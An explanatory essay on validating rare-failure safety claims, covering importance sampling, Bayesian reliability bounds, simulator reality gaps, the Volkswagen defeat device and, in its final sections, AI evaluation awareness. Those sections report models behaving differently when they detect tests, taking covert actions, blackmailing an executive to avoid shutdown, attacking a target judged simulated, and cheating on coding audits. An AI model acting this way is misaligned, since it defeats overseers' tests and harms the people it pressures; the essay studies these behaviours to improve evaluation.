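When there are too many situations to list, evaluators can have a program draw them at random, choosing the dangerous ones more often than they really occur, and then correct for the excess. This is importance sampling. If *f*(*x*) is the real probability of situation *x* and *g*(*x*) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure probability after *n* tests is

*P̂* = (1/*n*) × Σ *Y*ᵢ × *f*(*x*ᵢ)/*g*(*x*ᵢ),

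where *Y*ᵢ is 1 if the system failed test *i* and 0 if it passed. A situation that is 500 times more common in the test than in life produces 500 times too many failures, so each one counts as 1/500.

In the lane-keeping example, suppose half of 1,000 test drives are edge drives. About five of those 500 will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 5 × 0.002/1,000 = 10⁻⁵, close to the true 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The evaluator would need about 450,000 ordinary random drives to see five failures. The saving depends on knowing *f*. If edge drives are really ten times as common as the evaluator believes, the estimate will be about ten times too low.

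Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied the method to driving. They used records of real traffic to train simulated vehicles to choose dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test. Most moments of driving contain no useful information about crashes, so they removed the harmless ones from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to supply the surrounding traffic. They report evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. If the same speedup applied to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, a fleet would need to drive between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

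The corrected estimate is right on average, but the estimate from a single set of tests can be badly wrong. Suppose the assistant also fails on 1% of damp drives, which make up 1% of real drives. The true failure probability is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The evaluator thinks damp roads are harmless and includes them in only one test in 10,000. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 tests takes place on a damp road, in which case the estimate will stay near 10⁻⁵, about 11 times too low. Repeating the tests will probably give the same answer, which makes it look reliable. If one test does take place on a damp road and the car fails, that failure is weighted by 0.01/0.0001 = 100, and the estimate jumps to 10%.

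Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that importance sampling can underestimate the risk of learned systems, whose failures can occur anywhere, without any diagnostic showing the error. They propose calculating an upper bound on the failure probability instead of an exact estimate, because they can guarantee the bound under stated conditions.

Long drives can make the estimate unreliable even when the evaluator knows where the failures are. A drive's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. If the test doubles or halves the probability of each of 100 events, the weights can range from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰, and a few drives will determine the result. Feng's group avoids most of this problem by letting the surrounding traffic behave normally except at critical moments, so that nearly all the ratios are exactly 1. Yang, Sun and colleagues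 (2024) later use the test results to adjust the estimate when the car differs from the one the test was designed for. Neither these techniques nor automated search can reveal a kind of failure that the traffic model does not contain.

### Why stress tests work better for hardware

Electronics makers routinely test parts far outside their normal conditions and calculate a working life from the results. Heat speeds up many of the chemical processes that wear out a chip, and the Arrhenius equation gives the acceleration factor:

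*A* = exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)].

*T*₁ is the temperature in use and *T*₂ the temperature in the test, both in kelvin. *E* is the activation energy, which describes how strongly the process responds to heat, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. For a chip that runs at 55 °C (328 K), a test at 125 °C (398 K) and an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the factor is about 78. A thousand hours (about six weeks) in the oven then corresponds to nearly nine years of use.

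The acceleration factor depends strongly on the activation energy, rising from 22 at 0.5 eV to about 270 at 0.9 eV. The method is also invalid if the heat causes a failure that would never happen in use, such as melted solder. Within those limits, it works because the test and normal use involve the same process at different speeds, and engineers have measured how the speed depends on temperature.

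Software doesn't wear out. Littlewood explains that a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault, but it is uncertain when that input will next arrive. A harsh test therefore activates different faults by presenting different inputs, rather than by aging the program. If an evaluator makes rain 1,000 times as common, faults triggered by rain will appear about 1,000 times as often, while a fault triggered by low sun may hardly appear at all. No single factor can therefore convert the test result into years of normal driving. Importance sampling instead gives each situation its own weight, but those weights come from a survey of real use, not from a physical law.

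Evaluators can also try to save time by running the software faster. Butler and Finelli show that whether this works depends on how often the system receives an input in normal use. Flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, so a computer that tests them at that rate saves no time. Testing can go much faster than normal use for a shutdown system that has to respond once a month. If each test takes a tenth of a second, evaluators could expect to reach the first failure of such a system, with the same 10⁻⁹ requirement, in 16 days. However, checking whether each response was correct may take longer than producing it, which brings back the oracle problem.

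Some programs are small enough to test completely. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes testing a control algorithm, already in service, at 320 cases a second on each processor core. A program whose inputs are three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible input combinations. At that rate, a 32-core computer could try them all in under four hours, making a statistical bound and an operational profile unnecessary. A camera image has far more possible values, so exhaustive testing can cover a simple shutdown rule inside a car but not the perception software.

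### Adding what the evaluator already knew

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini reached a conclusion as discouraging as Butler and Finelli's. As Littlewood later described it, a system that has run for a given time without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running for the same time again without failing. The argument assumes almost no prior knowledge of the system. If every failure probability from 0 to 1 seems equally likely before testing, the chance of *m* further successes after *n* successes is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is about one half when *m* equals *n*.

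Engineers usually know more than this, because they have seen the design, reviewed the code and perhaps proved parts of it correct. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with the test results, but it requires a prior, meaning a full statement of how likely they think each possible failure probability is. Few people can justify such a statement in detail, and the details they can't justify may determine the result. In 2011, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a remedy now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor commits to only one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable result.

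One such belief is that the software may be free of faults altogether. If the assessor gives this a probability θ and assumes nothing else, the chance that a system with *n* clean demands survives another *n* is at least the smallest value of

[θ + (1 − θ)*x*²] / [θ + (1 − θ)*x*],

where *x* is the chance that a faulty version would have survived the first *n*. The worst case is neither a very bad program, which the test would have exposed, nor a very good one, which would probably survive again. It lies in between. With θ at 10%, the guaranteed chance is 48%, almost the even bet that Littlewood and Strigini derived from ignorance. With 50% it is 83%, and with 90% it is 97%. With no belief in perfection at all, the calculation guarantees nothing.

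A belief in perfection makes sense for a short shutdown routine but not for software that recognises pedestrians. For a learned system, the assessor might instead have some confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than a strict goal ε, and use clean tests to support a weaker claim *b*. At worst, the system is either exactly at the goal or just short of meeting the claim. After *n* clean demands, the odds that it meets the claim are then at least

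θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − *b*)]^*n*.

The table shows how many demands without a failure give 95% confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, if the strict goal is 1 in 10,000.

| Confidence beforehand in the strict goal | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,700 |
| 50% | 3,300 |
| 90% | 830 |

The confidence θ determines the starting odds, and the gap between the goal and the claim determines how quickly each clean demand improves them. If the assessor's only prior belief is about the claim, so that ε equals *b*, testing adds nothing in the worst case, because a system just inside the limit and one just outside it would pass almost equally often. The ordinary 3/*n* rule requires 3,000 clean demands. A cautious assessor who starts with doubts needs more than that, and only one with good prior evidence needs fewer.

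In Kalra and Paddock's problem, conservative Bayesian inference reduces the distance that a car must drive without a death from 275 million miles to about 76 million, if the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is ten times safer than human drivers. But the assessor needs evidence for that 90%. Littlewood found surprisingly little evidence linking particular development methods to reliability in use, and even a method that produces good programs on average can produce a bad one. Edge tests can provide some of that evidence, as long as the assessor does not also count them among the *n* clean demands. Conservative Bayesian inference is a good reply to the charge that Bayesian assessors invent their priors, because it reduces the number of beliefs they have to justify, but they still have to justify the rest.

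### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. A developer might use one to argue that a car with the lane-keeping assistant leaves its lane without warning on no more than about two drives in 100,000. These figures are again invented.

| Kind of drive | Share of drives | Evidence | Failures per 100,000 drives, at most |
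|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99.9% | 3 million clean drives in use | 0.1 |
| Listed edge situations | 0.1% | 300 clean edge tests | 1 |
| Situations nobody listed | 0.001% | None, so the case assumes it always fails | 1 |

The first row is accurate only if drivers or instruments noticed every failure. The second depends on weather and traffic records for the 0.1%, and on the staged situations being like the real ones. The third is a judgement, and it contributes as much to the total as all the edge tests. A reviewer who thinks that unlisted situations are ten times as common would raise the total from about 2 to about 11, and the results in the other rows could not be used to refute this. Including an allowance that somebody can challenge is still better than leaving the row out, which would mean assuming that the list is complete.

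Assessors of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had to combine evidence of this kind without a formula. The software that shuts down its reactor has about 100,000 lines of code. According to Littlewood, they had records of how the software was produced, a very large automated analysis of the code, and the results of intensive testing. The analysis could not handle parts of the code, and the tests did not represent the demands the system would meet in operation, so neither gave a failure probability. The assessors agreed that the evidence supported one failure in 1,000 demands, but not the one in 10,000 originally required. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that one in 1,000 was enough.

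It could be enough partly because Sizewell B also has a much simpler, hard-wired backup to the software. Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two such systems, since a situation that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Littlewood suggests multiplying the primary system's failure probability by the probability that the backup has any fault at all. If the software fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup has a fault, both fail together at most once in a million demands, as long as the presence of a fault in the backup is independent of the software's failures. Testing could never demonstrate one in a million directly, but it can support one in 10,000, and the backup may be simple enough to prove fault-free mathematically. A car with a complex driving system and a simple emergency brake could use the same structure.

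Even a rough estimate can change which part of a system engineers try to improve. In an example from Ashmore, a hazard occurs if one component fails, which has a probability of 10⁻⁵, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup's failure probability is 10⁻². Analysts sometimes enter an absurdly low figure for the software, such as 10⁻³¹, and the single component then appears to account for all the risk. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the probability that both the program and its backup fail is 10⁻⁴, assuming independence, so together they are ten times as likely to cause the hazard as the single component.

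Edge tests also check the assumptions behind a safety case, and a single test can disprove one. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had tried to avoid any dependency on satellite navigation signals and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working. One failure was enough to disprove the claim, without an operational profile or confidence bound, because the developer had claimed that this could never happen.

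After release, the predictions in a safety case can be compared with what happens, if somebody collects the right data. American companies must report crashes of their automated cars to the federal government, but not the miles those cars have driven. IIHS notes that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and that other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

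## Whether behaviour under test carries over to use

The safety case for the lane-keeping assistant used 300 clean edge tests as evidence about real roads. This assumes that the car would behave the same way in use, which may be wrong. Rain from a nozzle can differ from natural rain, and a system that copes with hard situations may still fail in easy ones. Some systems can also detect a test and behave differently during it.

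### Simulated roads and artificial rain

Engineers call the difference between a simulated test and its real counterpart the reality gap. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways it can mislead engineers. If the simulator is easier than the real world, the car passes tests it would fail on the road, which gives false confidence. A simulator can also produce false alarms, so engineers waste time on faults the real car doesn't have.

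Engineers validate a simulator by running the same situation in simulation and with a real car and comparing the results. Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars in Europe, set out a procedure for this in *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), for use from January 2026. The carmaker first checks its simulation against its own physical tests, then predicts the results for a grid of speeds and positions. Euro NCAP then tests the real car in a random selection of these cases. The carmaker has already submitted its predictions, so it cannot tune them to the selected cases.

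The simulated and real results must agree in at least 75% of the checks in each group of scenarios. When the car approaches another from behind, for example, the two impact speeds may differ by up to 1 m/s (3.6 km/h), a tolerance Euro NCAP marks as provisional. With eight checks in a group, a simulation that was right in only 60% of cases would still have about a 32% chance of passing.

The procedure is less strict in what Euro NCAP calls the extended range. There it drops the tolerances on speed and timing, shifts the two deceleration curves so that braking starts at the same moment, and compares only their shapes. A simulated car that braked half a second late, and so travelled seven metres further at 14 m/s, could still do well on this comparison. Makers may also assume "perfect perception", meaning that the simulated sensors detect every object within an idealised field of view.

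Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that their simulation went wrong in perception. They drove a small robot car around indoor tracks with obstacles. One driving program used a neural network to steer directly from camera images, while the other located obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit something or left its lane.

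| Program and track | Everything real | Everything simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car and sensors, virtual obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, difficult track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, difficult track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

On the difficult track, the camera program failed in simulation but not in reality, while in the other two cases real failures did not appear in simulation. The camera program failed even when a real car was moving, as long as its images were simulated, so errors in the simulated car's motion cannot have been the main cause. The network had been trained on real images and probably misread the simulated ones. In the second case, the real and simulated cars completed all eight runs once the researchers gave the planner the obstacles' true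 positions, so the main problem was that the simulated depth sensor had been too good. The simulated car also turned left on a radius 45% too small, but this mattered less.

With so few runs, four failures in eight against none in eight would arise by chance about one time in 13. The 50% failure rate is also only rough, because the researchers kept running the real car until it had succeeded at least four times. The five-to-nothing result in the first row is harder to attribute to chance. The experiment cannot show how large the gap is for a full-sized car, but it suggests that "perfect perception" is a risky assumption.

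Track tests use real sensors, but the weather on a track may be artificial. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements at the CARISSMA test facility, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm an hour produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm. A car that coped at the highest setting therefore coped with only about 31 mm an hour. The paper also cites a study in which a laser sensor's view of its target got worse as the artificial rain increased, then partly recovered at 120 mm an hour, apparently because different nozzles had changed the size and spread of the drops. It proposes describing each path through the spray by the real rainfall it most resembles, with a margin of error, such as 11.5 ± 0.3 mm an hour.

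The best available remedy seems to be mixing real sensor data with virtual obstacles, then checking randomly chosen cases with a real car and nothing simulated. The hardest part is validating the simulator near the operating limits, because most real data come from ordinary driving and nobody can stage a real collision with a pedestrian. Even small errors in a model can change its results significantly, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

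Validation also has to measure the right thing. A study can show that simulated images look realistic without showing that the car brakes for the same pedestrians in simulation as in reality. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 survey of the reality gap, 222 reported some form of measurement or validation, but only 61 measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

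Regulators have begun to ask for such evidence. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted global rules for automated driving that require makers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An amendment proposed that month, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require makers to document each simulation tool's scope and limits.

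### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

A load test on a wing or a beam also vouches for lighter loads. For an automated system, the same inference requires that

*p*(easier situation) ≤ *p*(harder situation),

where *p* is the probability of failure. Learned systems often break this rule, partly because "easier" usually means easier for people.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined several families of language models in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*. The models did better on questions that people found easier. But even the larger, more heavily trained models had no range of easy questions in which they made no mistakes or in which people could reliably catch them. A user therefore could not make the models safe to rely on by asking only simple questions.

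*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) paired questions so that one was strictly harder than the other, then measured how often a model that had solved the harder question also solved the easier one. GPT-4 did best, at 92.2%, so it failed the easier question about one time in 13. Some of these failures came from misreading the question or being distracted by redundant information. A person who can solve the harder problem would also slip occasionally, but one failure in 13 is far too many to support a claim that routine failures are rare.

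Those models are now obsolete, and their successors solve much harder problems, but the mismatch remains. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) set word puzzles in which models missed "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people found them easily. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports visual tasks, such as counting connected shapes, on which three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. The test has only 85 items, all of a kind that suits people, so these scores don't show how often models fail at easy work in general. But they show that a model can excel at difficult work and still fail almost entirely at a task people find trivial.

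Models are also bad at judging which problems are easy for them. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam with an irrelevant detail added to some of the questions. The detail hurt performance most on problems the models had rated as easy. The models could identify the hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest had little to do with how often they succeeded. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) finds that as models reason more, what is difficult for them differs more from what is difficult for humans, and warns that human difficulty labels may increasingly misdescribe what models find hard.

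Some recent results suggest the opposite. *ArgGYM* (2026) tested models on logical arguments generated at graded levels of difficulty, and a higher level predicted less success in 11 of 12 tasks. After controlling for the structure of each argument, the level had no detectable effect in 11 of the 12. A difficulty ranking can therefore hold for a learned system when it follows from measurable features of the problem. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that stronger models' mistakes were harder to distinguish from human mistakes than weaker models' mistakes were. This may make future failures easier for people to anticipate, but the comparison covered only tasks that both people and models got wrong, so it left out the easy tasks that only models fail.

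The likelihood-ratio example for operators depends on the assumption that the machine that does better at the edge also does better in routine work. Otherwise, an edge test can lead operators to choose the wrong machine. Suppose assistant A succeeds on 90% of edge drives and 99% of routine ones, while assistant B succeeds on 60% and 99.9%. A looks much better in an edge test. But if one drive in a thousand is an edge drive, A fails on about 1% of all drives and B on 0.14%, so A fails about seven times as often.

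An evaluator can still infer from success in harsh conditions that a system will succeed in milder ones where physics supports it. A car that stops within 40 metres on a wet road will normally do so when the same road is dry, provided that its software notices the obstacle both times. The software itself needs direct testing on a large random sample of ordinary tasks, which is usually inexpensive. Evaluators have to run the sample again after engineers repair a failure found in extreme conditions, because the repair may worsen routine performance. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training a language model only on hard examples did not reliably improve its performance on easy ones, and sometimes left it worse than before any training.

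### How a road test exposed Volkswagen

A car can also pass a test because its software has recognised that the car is being tested. In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars in everyday driving. The university's engine research centre received about $69,000 for the work, according to its slides (CAFEE, 2019). Its engineers tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 in California.

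West Virginia University engineers first tested the cars on rollers in a laboratory while instruments sampled the exhaust. The cars emitted almost nothing, which impressed one of the engineers, according to Magzter's *How Could Volkswagen's Top Engineers Not Have Known?* On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another Volkswagen emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, as the university reports in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The limit is 0.043 grams per kilometre, according to UBC Wiki's *VW NOx emissions WVU*, so the Jetta emitted roughly 0.6 to 1.5 grams per kilometre.

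Volkswagen had installed a "defeat device", software that detected the laboratory test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The software let the emission controls work fully during the test and cut them back on the road. Repeating the laboratory test on any number of cars would not have revealed this.

A car can emit more on the road than in the laboratory without recognising the test, because engineers can tune its engine for the speeds and temperatures in the official cycle. MIT News describes excess road emissions from ten major makers' diesel cars in Europe, where the excess had not been illegal. According to MarkLines' *VW and Diesel Emission Crisis (Part 1)*, Volkswagen's American emissions were too high for such tuning to explain. The clearest way to show that a car recognises the test is to keep the driving the same and change only the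 cue it might be using, for instance by running the official speed pattern while turning the steering wheel.

The European Union has required road tests for new car models since 2017. Software has more trouble detecting these tests because the route, traffic and weather vary. The West Virginia group used the same combination of laboratory and road tests on other diesels. In *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, Besch, Chalagalla and Carder report emissions of 4 to 8 times the standard from 2015 Jeeps in urban and rural driving, and up to about 25 times the standard from Ram trucks on highways.

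### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's detection software, which engineers wrote deliberately. This can happen because tests tend to share features, such as invented company names and an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, and their purpose.

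To measure whether a model recognises tests, evaluators commonly either count how often its written reasoning mentions one or train a simple classifier, called a probe, on its internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A probe may succeed because test prompts are worded differently, so a good score does not show that the model uses the distinction or that it affects what the model does.

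In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published a joint study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. During an experimental training run, the rate at which the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also altered the reasoning to see whether this awareness affected behaviour. The models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not.

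A simple formula shows what this does to a test result. If the model recognises a fraction *a* of the tests, then

measured rate = *a* × *m*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *m*₀,

where *m*₁ is its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test and *m*₀ its rate when it thinks the situation is real. Anthropic reported figures of this kind in 2025 for Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed someone in 6.5% of the runs in which it said it was in a test and 55.1% of those in which it said the situation was real. With these rates, a rise in awareness from 2% to 20.6% would cut the measured rate from 54% to 45%, and a rise to 90% would cut it to 11%. The model would be no safer in use. (Combining two studies of different models is only an illustration, and Opus 4 may have judged the situation real in runs that differed in other ways too.)

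Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much awareness of being tested matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises several. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. The adjustment can therefore work, at least on a model built to have the problem. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that when reasoning models mention being tested, it has little effect on what they do. A finding by Nayan and colleagues (2026) could reconcile these results. They found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, so a model could recognise a test without acting on it.

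Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. Mythos 5, for example, kept attacking a real target in a cyber evaluation after deciding that the target was simulated. A model that breaks into systems more freely because it believes they are fake will look worse in a test than in use, and it becomes dangerous when it mistakes real use for a test.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now treat this as a practical obstacle. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Anthropic reported in 2026 that an outside evaluator had declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. This was sensible, because good behaviour from a model that knows it is being tested is weak evidence, and an assessment based on it could easily have done more harm than none.

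### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Anthropic's blackmail figures come from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the agent reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the agent down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

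Critics object that the scenario forced this result. The emails combined a threat, a secret and a deadline, and the usual ways of objecting to a decision were missing or did not work. A model trained on fiction might well continue such a story with blackmail because the plot seems to lead there. Anthropic acknowledged much of this, saying it had deliberately limited the options so that the model had to choose between failing at its goal and doing harm. It also said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

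Summerfield and colleagues (2025), at Britain's AI Security Institute, criticise research on scheming AI more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare this research with the claims of the 1960s and 1970s that apes had learned human language, which relied heavily on anecdotes and generous interpretation. They ask for clear hypotheses and proper control conditions. Anthropic's study included some controls. When the agent faced neither replacement nor a conflict with its assigned goal, the models did not misbehave, so the pressure caused the misbehaviour. But these controls do not show whether a model under similar pressure would resort to blackmail if it had a reasonable alternative.

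Defenders of these tests reply that rare pressures do occur when enough people use a system. Suppose agents handle 100 million tasks a day, one task in a million puts an agent under comparable pressure, and the agent does something harmful in 10% of those cases. That makes ten harmful acts a day. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends entirely on the one-in-a-million rate, which nobody has measured. If the behaviour occurs only with the exact arrangement of emails that Anthropic wrote, the true rate could be practically zero.

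The disagreement is therefore about whether the behaviour persists as evaluators make the situation less contrived. In AISI's July incident, an agent invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, even though nobody had scripted a threat or a secret. Its instructions were unclear and it was in a test, which gives the critics a partial answer, but the incident still makes it hard to argue that models deceive and pressure people only when a researcher has left them no other option. The 96% figure remains useful as proof that these models could behave this way, but not as an estimate of how often they would.

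### Bringing tests closer to real use

The most obvious way to keep models from recognising tests is to make the scenarios more realistic. Anthropic's researchers used actual codebases in their coding audits, which made the audits much harder to distinguish from real work, but the models' rate of cheating did not change significantly. Perhaps recognition had little effect on that behaviour, or perhaps the models still noticed cues that the judge had missed. A scenario that fools one model may also not fool its successor. Developers can suppress a model's internal signs of awareness that it is being tested, as Hua and colleagues did, and see whether its behaviour changes. Outside evaluators usually can't, because they lack access to the model's internals.

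An unannounced test removes the most obvious cue that a test is under way. The Volkswagen road tests worked because nothing in ordinary driving matched the laboratory routine. Evaluators could slip test tasks into an AI agent's normal work, with the consent of the company that uses it. However, any task that could cause real harm needs fake accounts or recipients, which the agent may spot. Unannounced tests are therefore most useful for behaviour that does no damage, such as claiming to have checked a document that the agent never opened.

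Replaying real cases avoids the need to invent situations. A developer takes recorded tasks, with users' permission and private details removed, and has a new model redo them from some point onwards. The tasks then occur in roughly their natural proportions, as an operational profile requires. But if the new model does something the old one did not, such as opening a different file or phoning a different supplier, the record contains no response and someone has to simulate one. The further the new run departs from the record, the more it resembles an ordinary simulated test. Replay also misses tasks that people will give the new model only because it is more capable.

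Monitoring a system in use avoids the gap between test conditions and real ones, but it finds failures only after they have begun. When failures are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber correct ones. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one task in 100,000, and a monitor catches 90% of these cases but wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000. In a million tasks, it will raise about nine correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so a reviewer who checks 100 alarms will find about one real failure.

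Carmakers will have to do this kind of monitoring under the new UN rules. The draft required them to report critical and significant occurrences in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. These reports can also be used to check the tests. If simulation predicted one unwarned lane departure in 100,000 drives and the fleet has one in 10,000, the tests underestimated the rate of that failure by a factor of ten, provided both figures use the same definition.
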